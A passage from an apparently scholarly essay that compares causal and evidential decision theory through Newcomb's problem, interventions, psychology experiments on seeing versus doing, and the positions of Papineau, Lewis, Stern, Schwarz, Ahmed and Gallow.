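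Evidential theorists do not think that an agent can use every correlation to get what it wants. In the smoking example, people who quit to avoid cancer have the gene that causes it as often as smokers do, so they lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. An evidential theorist can accept this without taking a view about causation. Newcomb's problem is different because people who adopt a policy of one-boxing do leave with more money.

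Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, draws a parallel with chance. If a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin will land tails, it would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Lewis and Ned Hall agree about the bet but describe the chance differently. Lewis says the chance of heads is still one half, but the agent should let the crystal ball override it. Hall says the chance itself is unusual in such a case. Price thinks decision theorists should treat causation similarly. He recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, but agrees with causal theorists about more realistic cases.

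The best reply available to a causal theorist, I think, would normally begin with an experiment instead of a rule about time.

Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin to decide whether to take one box or both, the predictor can't foresee the tosses, and half the people are disposed to take one box. If she bases her predictions on their dispositions, about half the boxes will be full among those who take one box and among those who take both, so the correlation between choice and contents will disappear. The man with the envelopes can also toss a coin to decide whether to say "Click!" If he still finds no bills when he says it, and finds them as usual when he doesn't, the correlation persists under a test that would remove the effect of a common cause. A causal theorist could then agree with Dummett about the envelopes and still take both boxes.

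This test measures what changes when the act changes and the background stays the same, so it has an obvious connection with action. It does not assume that either choice is rational or depend on an arbitrary rule about the direction of time. But Price and Liu can still ask why these results should guide an agent whose choice was not settled by a coin. Among such agents, one-boxers still end up richer. The causal theorist can only answer that she wants to know what her act would add to what is already there, and an evidential theorist will not accept that this is all that matters. The dilemma therefore shows that causal decision theory rests on a commitment to causal effects that the agent's standpoint alone cannot justify, but it does not refute the theory.

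The coin in the experiment makes the choices independent of the prediction, but deliberation does not do this for an agent who chooses in the usual way. As the one choosing, she may be entitled to disregard forecasts of what she will do and compare her options by imagining an intervention on each. Whether her choice is actually independent of the prediction depends on what led to it and what the predictor knew.

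## Experiments on how people regard their own choices

Woodward conjectures that people and some animals treat their voluntary actions as interventions by default, and psychologists can test this. They have compared what people infer when they observe an event with what people infer when someone causes it. They have also studied whether people choose an act because of what it would indicate.

### Predictions from seeing and from doing

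*Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen. In the second, 48 students all studied the same records, which showed whether each of 20 chimpanzees had a raised or normal level of three invented substances. Half the students learned that one substance, pixin, probably caused the other two, sonin and xanthan. The rest learned that sonin caused pixin, which caused xanthan.

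The students then estimated how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have raised xanthan. They imagined either that someone had merely measured the animals' sonin or that someone had changed it. The table gives their average answers, with the correct answers in brackets:

| | Pixin causes both | Sonin → pixin → xanthan |
|---|---|---|
| Sonin happens to be raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Sonin happens to be normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
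| Someone raises sonin | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Someone lowers sonin | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

When pixin was the common cause, the students' estimates differed by 11.5 animals depending on the level of sonin if they imagined measuring it, but by only 2.8 if they imagined changing it. The second figure should have been zero, but they discounted only about three quarters of the correlation. In the chain, where sonin does affect xanthan, they rightly discounted almost none of it. They had never seen anyone change an animal's sonin, so they must have worked out the difference between measuring sonin and changing it from the causal structure.

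Participants were less accurate in the third experiment, in which 32 students read about a bacterium that gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies. When 16 of the 20 dogs in the records were infected, students expected an average of 13.3 out of 20 new dogs to have antibodies after someone gave all 20 stomach trouble. The correct answer was 15. When only 4 were infected, they expected 8.3, and the correct answer was 5. Their estimates changed with the infection rate, but by less than they should have. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that some participants may have confused interventions with observations.

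These experiments show that people can reason about interventions, but the students were not making choices of their own. They also imagined someone treating every animal in a group, whatever its condition, so the treatment was independent of the common cause. Waldmann and Hagmayer attribute this independence to the free will of the person who intervenes. But if an experimenter freely sets a barometer to match the pressure, the setting still depends on the pressure.

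### Choosing by causal structure

Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, propose that people deliberate about their own decisions by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model.

*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support this theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a correlation between acts and outcomes, not on the correlation itself. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

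The school example shows why the causal structure should matter. Suppose two groups of parents hear that 84% of pupils pass at the expensive school and 56% at the ordinary one. One group is told that better teaching causes the whole gap, and the other that household wealth does. Parents who chose by correlation would make the same choice in either group, while parents who chose by causal effect would pay the fees only if they believed the teaching was better.

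However, an evidential decision theorist who already knows how wealthy she is would also refuse to pay when wealth explains the gap. An experiment can distinguish her from a causal theorist only if participants are unsure whether the common cause is present in their own case. Hagmayer and Sloman's direct comparison of choices with interventions is therefore better evidence for Woodward's conjecture than the fact that people attend to causal structure. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss cases in which people reason badly about the causes of their choices, including self-deception.

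### Rats at a lever

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, tested whether animals make a similar distinction. The rats first learned, without doing anything themselves, that a light led to both a sound and food:

sound ← light → food

Blaisdell and colleagues used 32 rats in the first experiment. The rats later expected food when they heard the sound, but not when they produced it themselves by pressing a lever. A simple association between the sound and food would make them expect food in both cases. The researchers concluded that a rat that only hears the sound infers that the light caused it, while a rat that has pressed the lever attributes the sound to the lever.

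*The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* reports further tests of this explanation. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that the original study called the lever press an intervention but treated it no differently from any other possible cause of the sound. If the rats would have responded the same way to a second light that could explain the sound, the result would show that they can weigh one cause against another, but not that they regard their own actions as special.

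A more mundane possibility is that pressing the lever leaves rats less time to check the feeder, which is how they show that they expect food. A good control is to train other rats that the sound itself leads to food. These rats should keep checking the feeder after they press the lever, unless pressing gets in the way.

If the rats did treat their lever presses as interventions, they were right to, because the timing of a rat's presses was unconnected to whether the light had come on.

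### Acting to produce a good sign

In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky described an experiment in which people seemed to act in order to produce a sign of good health. Participants held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could, exercised, and then tried again. Before the second attempt, the experimenters told some that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others that they tolerate it for less time. Participants tended to change their times in the direction they believed indicated a healthy heart, and most denied having done so on purpose.

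Keeping an arm in cold water for a few more seconds does not make anyone's heart healthier, and it is not evidence of a healthier heart if the person is doing it to get a better result. Participants could be reassured only if they treated their endurance as something they had observed about themselves. This departs from Woodward's default, but it is also poor evidential reasoning, because they ignored the evidence about why they had changed their times.

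Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer later investigated when this kind of self-deception occurs. Their participants heard that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence, then tracked dots on a screen as fast as they could. They adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when the researchers described their performance in vague terms, but not when they received exact values. Sloman and his colleagues concluded that people can treat their own actions as something they merely observe only if they have some leeway.

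Self-deception is harder in a choice between one box and two. Someone can hold her arm in the water a little longer without admitting it to herself, but she can hardly turn down $1,000 without noticing.

### Newcomb's problem as an experiment

Most non-philosophers in the early surveys of Newcomb's problem took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in 1974 did so, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson and 65% of 40 participants in a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Tversky. It then reports two new experiments with opposite results.

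In both experiments, a game-show host offers the player $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in 2 million predictions has already paid $1 million into the player's bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused the money, but in the second, 61 of 92 accepted it.

The researchers had added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers its information before the show, asked comprehension questions about all four possible outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right, and recruited participants through a different website. They think the new questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how the predictor worked and most of their participants still took one box. But the design can't separate the effects of the three changes, and each experiment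 excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks or comprehension questions.

Even a clear result would not show whether the participants regarded their choices as interventions. The researchers suspect that many people tacitly assume such a strong correlation must be causal. Someone who believes that refusing the $1,000 causes the payment adds an arrow from her choice to the payment in her causal graph, so she will refuse the $1,000 even if she evaluates her options by P(y | do(a)).

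Accepting the money is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking the next morning, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to have made. A causal decision theorist should hope to learn that she refused, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Yet 56 of the 61 people who accepted the money in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had accepted it. Some may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answer. Any others were ignoring the correlation even when their choice was a past event that they could treat as evidence, so we can't assume that they distinguished seeing from doing when they chose.

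*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that Shafir and Tversky's participants did not face a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because the program said to predict their choices did not exist and its stated accuracy was 92% for one-boxers but 83% for two-boxers. The unequal accuracy is not a serious problem for comparing evidential and causal reasoning. With 20 points in one box and possibly 250 in the other, the expected score on evidential reasoning is 230 for taking only the second box and 62.5 for taking both, while the causal argument for taking both is unaffected. It matters more whether the participants believed that the program had predicted their choices.

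### A control group for Newcomb's problem

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes an experiment with two boxes. One always held $1. The other held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The AI systems actually made no predictions. For the control group, a random device, rather than a predictor, determined whether the second box held the $3.

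| | Take one box with "AI" | Take one box with random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Second study (601 people) | 42–45% | 15% |

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends leaving the dollar behind when a random device fills the other box, but between 15% and 26% of people did. A survey without a control group may therefore overstate how many people take one box because of the prediction. The predictor still made a large difference. In a third study, 303 people considered everyday versions of the problem, such as a job interview, and chose the equivalent of one box in 11% of cases without a prediction, 27% with a prediction by AI and 37% with one by a human expert.

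Naito and Shirado interpret this as a shift from causal to evidential reasoning, but their payoffs raise a problem for that interpretation. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected payoff given the choice is 3p dollars for one box and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars for both, so an evidential decision theorist would take one box only if p is above two thirds. In the second study, participants who faced the AI put its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so an evidential decision theorist would take both. Some participants presumably gave higher estimates, but one-boxers and two-boxers had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

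Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also tend to act as they expect themselves to act. This may be true, but evidential decision theory doesn't recommend choosing this way. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For some, the AI always predicted two boxes, so the $3 box was always empty. After four rounds of this, 31% of this group still took only the empty box. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory seems to justify their choice unless they expected the pattern to change.

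In the first two studies, participants' views about free will and determinism had no detectable association with their choices. We might have expected an association if people took both boxes because they thought their choices had no earlier causes.

### When someone has predicted the choice

The evidence supports a modest version of Woodward's conjecture. People can distinguish interventions from observations, and they often apply the distinction to their own choices when the causal structure is clear. They apply it less reliably when they want a good result or face a predictor. Newcomb experiments are weak evidence for or against the conjecture because several kinds of reasoning can lead to the same choice.

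Even a universal habit of treating choices as interventions would not make a predicted choice independent of the prediction. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, researchers used participants' mouse movements to help predict their decisions with 73% accuracy before they made them. Suppose that half of all players take each option and that such a predictor is equally accurate about both groups. If she fills the opaque box according to her predictions, it will be full for 73% of one-boxers and 27% of two-boxers. This correlation will be there even if every player thinks of her choice as an intervention. (If 73% of people took the same option anyway, a predictor could reach that accuracy by always guessing it, and there would be no correlation.)

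The habit may still have served people well, because most of their actions are more like the rats' lever presses than like the choice in Newcomb's problem.

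## Causal decision theory without interventions

If causal decision theory applied only to agents who intervene, it would not apply to most people who face Newcomb's problem. But an act can have effects without being an intervention, so the theory may need only a way to distinguish an act's effects from things merely correlated with it. Papineau describes one way to do this, and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms described another in the early 1980s, more than a decade before Meek and Glymour stated the theory in terms of interventions.

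### How often an act makes the difference

A particular smoker, Jane Doe, cannot tell from the claim that smoking causes cancer whether smoking would give her cancer, because that depends on details of her situation that she doesn't know. Papineau argues that the claim can still guide her, because it implies that smoking is decisive in some circumstances, meaning that she would get cancer if she smoked and would not get it otherwise. To decide whether to smoke, she needs to know how likely she is to be in such circumstances.

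Papineau proves that statistics can supply this probability. Suppose an act A is independent of the other causes of a result R, and the act and the circumstances together determine whether R occurs. Let X be the circumstances that produce R in combination with A, and Y those that produce R with or without A.

- If the agent does A, the result occurs when X or Y holds, so P(R | A) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y).
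- If she does not, it occurs only when Y holds, so P(R | not A) = P(Y).
- The difference between the two is P(X) − P(X and Y), the probability that X holds and Y does not.

The act is decisive exactly when X holds and Y does not, so the difference in how often R occurs is also the probability that the act is decisive.

If A is correlated with another cause of R, this simple difference is too large or too small. Papineau therefore compares results with and without the act at each value of the other cause, then averages the differences, weighting each by the probability of that value. He calls the answer the average effect. Applying the adjustment formula to each option and subtracting gives the same number.

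In the school example, 80% of wealthy children pass at the ordinary school and 90% at the expensive one. On Papineau's account, 80% of them would pass at either school, 10% would fail at either, and the remaining 10% would pass only at the expensive school. The effect can differ between groups. If the expensive school raised the pass rate by 10 points for wealthy children and by 20 for the others, its average effect would be 15 points, because half of all households are wealthy.

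The proof assumes that the act never prevents the result. A school might enable 15% of its pupils to pass and cause 5% who would have passed elsewhere to fail. The pass rates would then differ by 10 points, the probability of helping minus the probability of harming. A parent who cares only about whether her child passes can still use that figure.

Papineau extends the account to an indeterministic world, in which the act and the circumstances fix only the chance of the result. The average effect is then the average change the act makes to that chance. He concludes that indeterminism makes no practical difference to a rational agent.

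This calculation does not require the act to be an intervention. Papineau accepts that the average effect equals the correlation that would hold if the act were an intervention, but he thinks that saying so only restates the calculation. An agent can therefore calculate P(y | do(a)) without believing that her act is an intervention.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box both cause the payoff. Among people whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes receive $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. The average effect of taking both is therefore $1,000, however likely the opaque box is to be full. This calculation works even for Schwarz's agent whose choice has no error term. She cannot intervene, but the predictor's evidence is sometimes misleading, so some people like her take both boxes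 when the opaque box is full.

An evidential decision theorist can accept every step of the calculation and still take one box. Papineau says that ordinary correlations are enough to predict what will follow an act, but that rational choices need to have a causal impact on the results the agent wants. Evidential decision theorists reject the second claim. His proof shows that a causal decision theorist can calculate what she cares about when her acts are confounded, but it does not support that claim.

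### Weights that the act does not alter

Lewis's version of causal decision theory starts from the agent's uncertainty about how outcomes depend on her acts. Stern gives the formula as:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) V(a, K)

The sum runs over dependency hypotheses K. Cr(K) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in K, and V(a, K) is the value of doing a if K is true. If K gives only chances for the outcomes, V(a, K) is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by their chances.

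The student who thinks that studying is pointless goes wrong because he considers only whether he will pass. On Lewis's method he should instead consider hypotheses such as these about how passing depends on studying, with invented credences:

- He will pass only if he studies (50%).
- He will pass either way (30%).
- He will fail either way (20%).

If passing is worth 100 units and studying subtracts 10, studying scores 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and not studying scores 30. The 50% is his credence that studying would be decisive. Papineau's method would estimate the same quantity from the records of similar students.

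In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If the agent weights them by her credences q and 1 − q, she gets the usual causal result that taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one. An evidential decision theorist can use the same hypotheses but weights them by Cr(K | a), so the two theories differ here only in the weights.

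Lewis gave a short argument that an agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Suppose she could. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how things depend on her acts, so the true one would have to include this influence. But that account would be true whatever she did, so she would have no influence over which account was true. Her act may be evidence for one hypothesis over another, but Lewis does not use this evidence when he weights the hypotheses.

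### When an intervention is evidence

Conditioning on an intervention was supposed to remove misleading correlations without Lewis's formula. Stern found that it can fail when the agent is unsure of the objective chances, and Schwarz illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose an agent can intervene to perform some act, and neither the act nor the intervention influences a certain good outcome. She considers two hypotheses, H1 and H2, equally likely. The intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9 on H1 and 0.1 on H2, and they are independent on both hypotheses.

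Before she decides, her probability for the outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she conditions on the intervention, she has to update her credences in the hypotheses as well:

- Cr(H1 | intervention) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9
- Cr(H2 | intervention) = (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.1
- Cr(outcome | intervention) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same figures can be put as frequencies for 200 agents, with each hypothesis true of half of them:

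| | Good outcome after intervention | Good outcome without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| H1 is true | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| H2 is true | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 100 (82%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The bottom row has a gap of 64 points, although the intervention makes no difference in either of the rows above. If the outcome is worth $100 to the agent, then under Jeffrey's formula, she should pay up to $64 to intervene, even though she would gain nothing by it.

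Stern points out that an agent who learns she has intervened should become more confident of H1, and therefore of the good outcome. But she would be mistaken to treat this as a reason to intervene. The intervention meets the formal requirements under either hypothesis, but it is correlated with the outcome in her beliefs because she doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

A defender of Pearl could restrict the rule to agents who are certain of a single causal model with known chances. Stern thinks the restriction would make the rule much less useful, because people seldom know the exact strength of every causal relationship. James Joyce suggested to him that Pearl could instead reply that an agent whose beliefs contain such a correlation does not face a genuine decision. Stern finds this hard to justify. The agent is certain that her choice is an intervention, and nothing else in the model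 determines it, so she has every reason to think the choice is hers.

### Stern's repair

In *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Stern combines interventions with Lewis's formula:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) V(do(a), K)

Each hypothesis K is now a causal graph together with objective chances for its variables. The agent works out what an intervention would lead to under each hypothesis, then averages the results using credences she has not updated on the intervention. In Schwarz's example, the good outcome has a chance of 0.9 on H1 and 0.1 on H2 whether or not she intervenes. The average is 0.5 either way, so she has no reason to pay anything.

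The repair also lets an agent decide what to do when she doesn't know what causes what. Suppose that a smoker is 80% confident that a gene explains the whole correlation between smoking and cancer, and 20% confident that smoking raises her risk by 10 percentage points. If avoiding cancer is worth 100 units to her, the expected loss from smoking is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units. If the pleasure of smoking is worth only 1 unit, she should quit. She should keep smoking if she were less than 10% confident that it raises her risk, because the expected loss would then be less than 1 unit.

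Stern's hypotheses are also less detailed than Lewis's, because a causal graph can leave out most of the world as long as it includes the common causes of the variables it contains. Stern lets a hypothesis cover a range of chance distributions, so an agent who is still deciding doesn't need a view about the chance that she will intervene, which would be awkward for her to have.

The rule still evaluates each option as an intervention, so Stern acknowledges that it matches causal decision theory only if agents must represent themselves as intervening whenever they make a genuine choice. He rejected that requirement two years later in *Decision and Intervention*.

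### Agents who may not be intervening

If an agent is unsure whether she is intervening, a natural idea is to average the two scores, weighting the causal score by her confidence that she is intervening and the evidential score by the remainder. Stern considers someone who faces a 95% accurate predictor and is 50% confident that she is intervening. Let q be her probability that the opaque box is full.

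- One box: 0.5 × ($1,000,000 × q) + 0.5 × $950,000 = $500,000 × q + $475,000
- Two boxes: 0.5 × ($1,000,000 × q + $1,000) + 0.5 × $51,000 = $500,000 × q + $26,000

One-boxing wins by $449,000. The mixed rule recommends two boxes only if her confidence that she is intervening exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%, so even a slight doubt about whether her choice is independent of the prediction leads her to take one box.

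Stern does not adopt the mixed rule, because an agent may know that some common causes affect her choice and others do not. Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for her zombie costume, knows that her iron levels have nothing to do with her intention. But she thinks she may be weirdly obsessed with Halloween, and that this obsession makes children colour their skin and also gets them ostracised at school. Because she can't be sure that she is intervening, the mixed rule makes her count the full correlation between yellowish skin and everything else, including fatigue, which she knows to be irrelevant.

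His final rule evaluates the intention to act, and lets each hypothesis specify what causes that intention:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) V(intention to do a, K)

If nothing else in the graph causes Moriah's intention, the intention is an intervention and gives her no evidence about her social prospects. If an obsession causes it, the intention is evidence that her classmates will ostracise her. She gives no credence to the hypothesis that iron deficiency causes it, so fatigue does not affect the calculation.

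In Newcomb's problem, this rule gives an agent who is certain that she is not intervening the evidential scores, $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both, so she takes one box, while an agent who is certain that she is intervening takes both. In Fisher's example, a smoker who suspects that the gene influences her intention may have a reason to abstain, even though abstaining cannot protect her. Stern accepts this result but acknowledges that most philosophers think she should smoke.

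Stern supports his rule with a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. A woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths unless she is one herself, and she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If her choice is treated as an intervention, it does not change the probability that she is a psychopath, and she should press if that probability is low enough. Most philosophers think she should not. Stern's rule gives the same result, because her intention to press would be a sign that she is about to kill herself.

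Stern suggests that people regard themselves as intervening by default, and that Egan's case disrupts this habit. Even someone who thinks she is intervening has to ask whether she is a psychopath before she can decide about the button, and asking this makes her notice that her decision may be evidence about the answer. The smoker doesn't need to ask whether she has the gene, because smoking is better for her either way. This plausibly explains why the two cases seem different, but it supports Stern's rule only if the judgment about the button is correct.

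For agents who aren't intervening, Stern's final rule recommends what evidential decision theory does, so it doesn't defend causal decision theory in their case. A causal theorist who wants the same advice for all agents has to keep causal decision theory's recommendations without assuming that the options are interventions.

### Whether the repair makes interventions redundant

Schwarz argues that the 2017 repair already contains what such a theorist needs. The repair guards against misleading correlations in two ways, and Schwarz thinks the first is enough. First, Lewis's weights stop the act from counting as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Second, the do-operator breaks any correlation that remains within a hypothesis.

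For Newcomb's problem, he uses two causal models with the same graph but different chances. In one, the predictor is certain to have predicted one-boxing, and in the other, two-boxing. This fits the problem because the box's contents are no longer a matter of chance when the agent chooses. Each model fixes the contents, so conditioning on the ordinary act of taking one box cannot change their probability. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more than taking one, as before.

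If this works, the causal theorist no longer needs an outside cause of the choice, so it does not matter if the only such cause is a muscle twitch. The resulting theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Schwarz concludes that causal models can be useful in decision theory but interventions are redundant.

A conversation with Stern persuaded Schwarz that this was too quick. In *IDT again*, he explains that the two models conflict with a standard assumption about causal graphs, the Minimality Condition, which forbids arrows that could be removed without violating the Causal Markov Condition. If the box is certain to be full, it is also certain to be full given either prediction. The arrow from the prediction to the contents is then unnecessary, so Minimality requires removing it, even though the prediction caused the box to be full.

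The modeller could insist that the contents still depend on the prediction, even when their overall probability is 1. But then the choice is likely to become evidence about the contents again, because one-boxing makes it more probable that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Preventing this would require a one-way dependence, in which the prediction bears on the choice but not the reverse, and ordinary conditional probabilities don't behave like that. Schwarz doesn't think such probabilities are unreasonable, but observes that they would have causal relations built into them, so it would be unsurprising if they yielded a causal decision theory.

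With orthodox causal models, the agent seems to be left with a single hypothesis that includes the predictor's success rate. Under this hypothesis, her choice is correlated with the box's contents, and she can hardly treat her decision as an independent error term when she expects the predictor to have foreseen it. Schwarz finds it hard to see how two-boxing could then be rational, even on Stern's 2017 rule, and becomes more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory.

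This is a problem for the proposal to use whole causal models as dependency hypotheses. Lewis's own hypotheses avoid it because they are propositions about what depends on what, and they do not have to satisfy Minimality. Papineau's calculation also avoids it because it needs only one model with ordinary probabilities, in which the prediction influences the contents and the choice is correlated with both. The agent compares the payoffs of her two options given a full box, does the same given an empty one, and weights the comparisons by her unconditional probabilities for the contents. She may hold the contents fixed because, in the graph, they are not an effect of her choice.

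Like the adjustment formula, the calculation fails if some combinations never occur. If the predictor cannot be wrong, nobody with a full box ever takes both, so the causal theorist has to say what would have happened in a case that never occurs.

### Bets on a determined past

Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a decision in which the past leaves no room for exceptions. Suzie believes in soft determinism, the view that people act freely although the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition P and requires her to take one of them. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. Her winnings and losses are:

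| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie can't affect the state of the world millions of years ago. If her credence in P is p, causal decision theory gives these scores:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses. Under causal decision theory, she should still take a bet she is certain to lose when she could take one she is certain to win.

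The theory gets this result by giving weight to outcomes that cannot occur. Suppose Suzie is going to lower her hand. To evaluate Bet 1, a causal theorist asks what would happen if she raised it. On Lewis's account, the answer depends on a world whose past matches the actual one until just before the choice, when a small miracle, such as a neuron firing against the actual laws, makes Suzie raise her hand. P is still true in that world, so Bet 1 pays $10. A hypothetical intervention has the same effect because it keeps the past as it was and cancels the law that connects the past to the choice.

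Ahmed brings out the problem by rewriting the table in terms of whether the laws hold:

| | The laws hold | The laws are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Lose $1 | Win $10 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 is in effect a bet that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that they won't. In most decisions, imagining a miracle to work out what an act would cause does no harm, because nothing the agent values depends on whether the miracle happens. For example, if a causal theorist imagines one to work out what pushing a barometer's needle would do, the storm is unaffected. In Suzie's decision, however, the imagined miracle would itself make Bet 1 pay.

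### Replies on behalf of the causal theorist

Suzie might cross out the two impossible outcomes. Bet 1 would then lose $1, Bet 2 would win $1, and any decision theory would choose Bet 2. Ahmed replies that causal decision theory does not allow this. It holds the past fixed when it evaluates each option, so it has to give (Bet 1, P is true) the same weight p as (Bet 2, P is true). Crossing out impossible outcomes would also undermine two-boxing when the predictor cannot be wrong, because the only outcomes left would be $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

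Alternatively, the causal theorist could keep the laws and imagine a different past. If Suzie had raised her hand, the world would always have been slightly different and P would have been false, so Bet 1 would have lost. Ahmed thinks a theory that reasons back from acts to their causes in this way would not deserve to be called causal. The causal theorist would also need to explain why the prediction in Newcomb's problem stays fixed, since a past that led to a different choice might well have led to a different prediction. She might do this by changing only details of the past that made no difference to what the predictor saw, but she would then need a principled reason for holding some of the past fixed and not the rest.

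The problem may not arise on Menzies and Price's theory of causation. If the correlation between Suzie's raising her hand and P's being false survives the supposition that she controls her hand directly, then raising it counts as a cause of P's being false, and causal decision theory recommends Bet 2. Ahmed objects that if determinism is true, this theory implies that everything anyone does influences the distant past. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all. Anyone who accepts this surprising consequence can keep causal decision theory.

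Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* suggests a different defence, since it also concerns bets that an agent knows she would lose. In one example, an agent can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but a reliable oracle tells her that it will land tails. Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses the chance of heads, so it values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 and implies that she should accept it. Gallow considers this terrible advice and traces it to a mistake about what would happen if she bet. The coin's result doesn't depend on her choice, so she should hold the result fixed as well as the chance. Betting would then lose her $50, so she should refuse.

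This correction removes one kind of sure loss from causal decision theory, but it doesn't help Suzie. The coin will land tails whether or not the agent bets, but P is false only if Suzie takes Bet 1. Holding fixed whatever is causally independent of her choice means holding P fixed, which is why Bet 1 looked better.

A causal theorist could instead stand by Bet 1 and explain away the intuition against it. Gallow argues that people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over the facts. In one of his examples, two boxes each contain $100 if someone predicted that the agent would take the left one, and $10 if not. Taking the left box looks attractive because it is good news about what the boxes contain. But a friend who could see inside would see no reason to prefer either box, and would think it a waste to pay $90 for the left one.

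The test seems at first to favour Bet 1 in Suzie's case. A friend who knew that P was true would expect Bet 1 to win $10 and Bet 2 to win $1, and a friend who knew that P was false would expect Bet 1 to lose less, so both would recommend Bet 1. But Suzie can follow this advice only if P is false, and she then loses $1. The friend who knows that P is true also knows that Suzie will not take Bet 1. In the two-box example, the friend's judgment does not rely on a breach of the laws of nature, because the story does not make it physically impossible for the prediction to be wrong.

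Causal theorists already accept that two-boxers end up with less money, so they might accept Suzie's loss in the same way. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor is infallible, but that everyone he has asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. The causal theorists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The survey is informal, but it suggests that they find Suzie's loss harder to accept than the two-boxers'. Ahmed adds that only someone with very odd beliefs would think she faced an infallible predictor, whereas plenty of sensible people are soft determinists.

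Finally, the causal theorist can say that if the past determines what Suzie does, she is not free, so decision theory has no advice for her. Ahmed replies that decision theory should apply to the decisions people actually face, whatever science discovers about their causes.

Ahmed also offers a version without determinism. Suppose Q describes some past state of the world, and the laws make Q 80% likely to be true if Suzie lowers her hand and 80% likely to be false if she raises it. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Causal decision theory recommends Bet 1 because it leaves her $2 better off than Bet 2 whether or not Q is true. Yet people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, while those who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

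This version is easier for a causal theorist to accept. Agents sometimes take each bet when Q is true and sometimes when Q is false, so Papineau's average effect is well defined. It favours Bet 1 without anyone having to imagine a miracle. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with an ancient state of the world in place of the prediction. A causal theorist who takes both boxes can take Bet 1 for the same reason. In the deterministic version, she has to explain why Suzie should base her choice on an outcome that the laws of nature rule out.

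## Intervening on the act, the disposition or the decision procedure

Nearly all the causal calculations so far have set the variable for the agent's act. But some of the act's causes also influenced the prediction. If the agent supposes a change to one of those causes instead, taking one box can come out better in a causal calculation.

### One graph, four variables

Suppose that a person's decision procedure, the rule or computation that produces her acts, shapes her disposition towards the boxes, and that the predictor reads her disposition:

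procedure → disposition → act

disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

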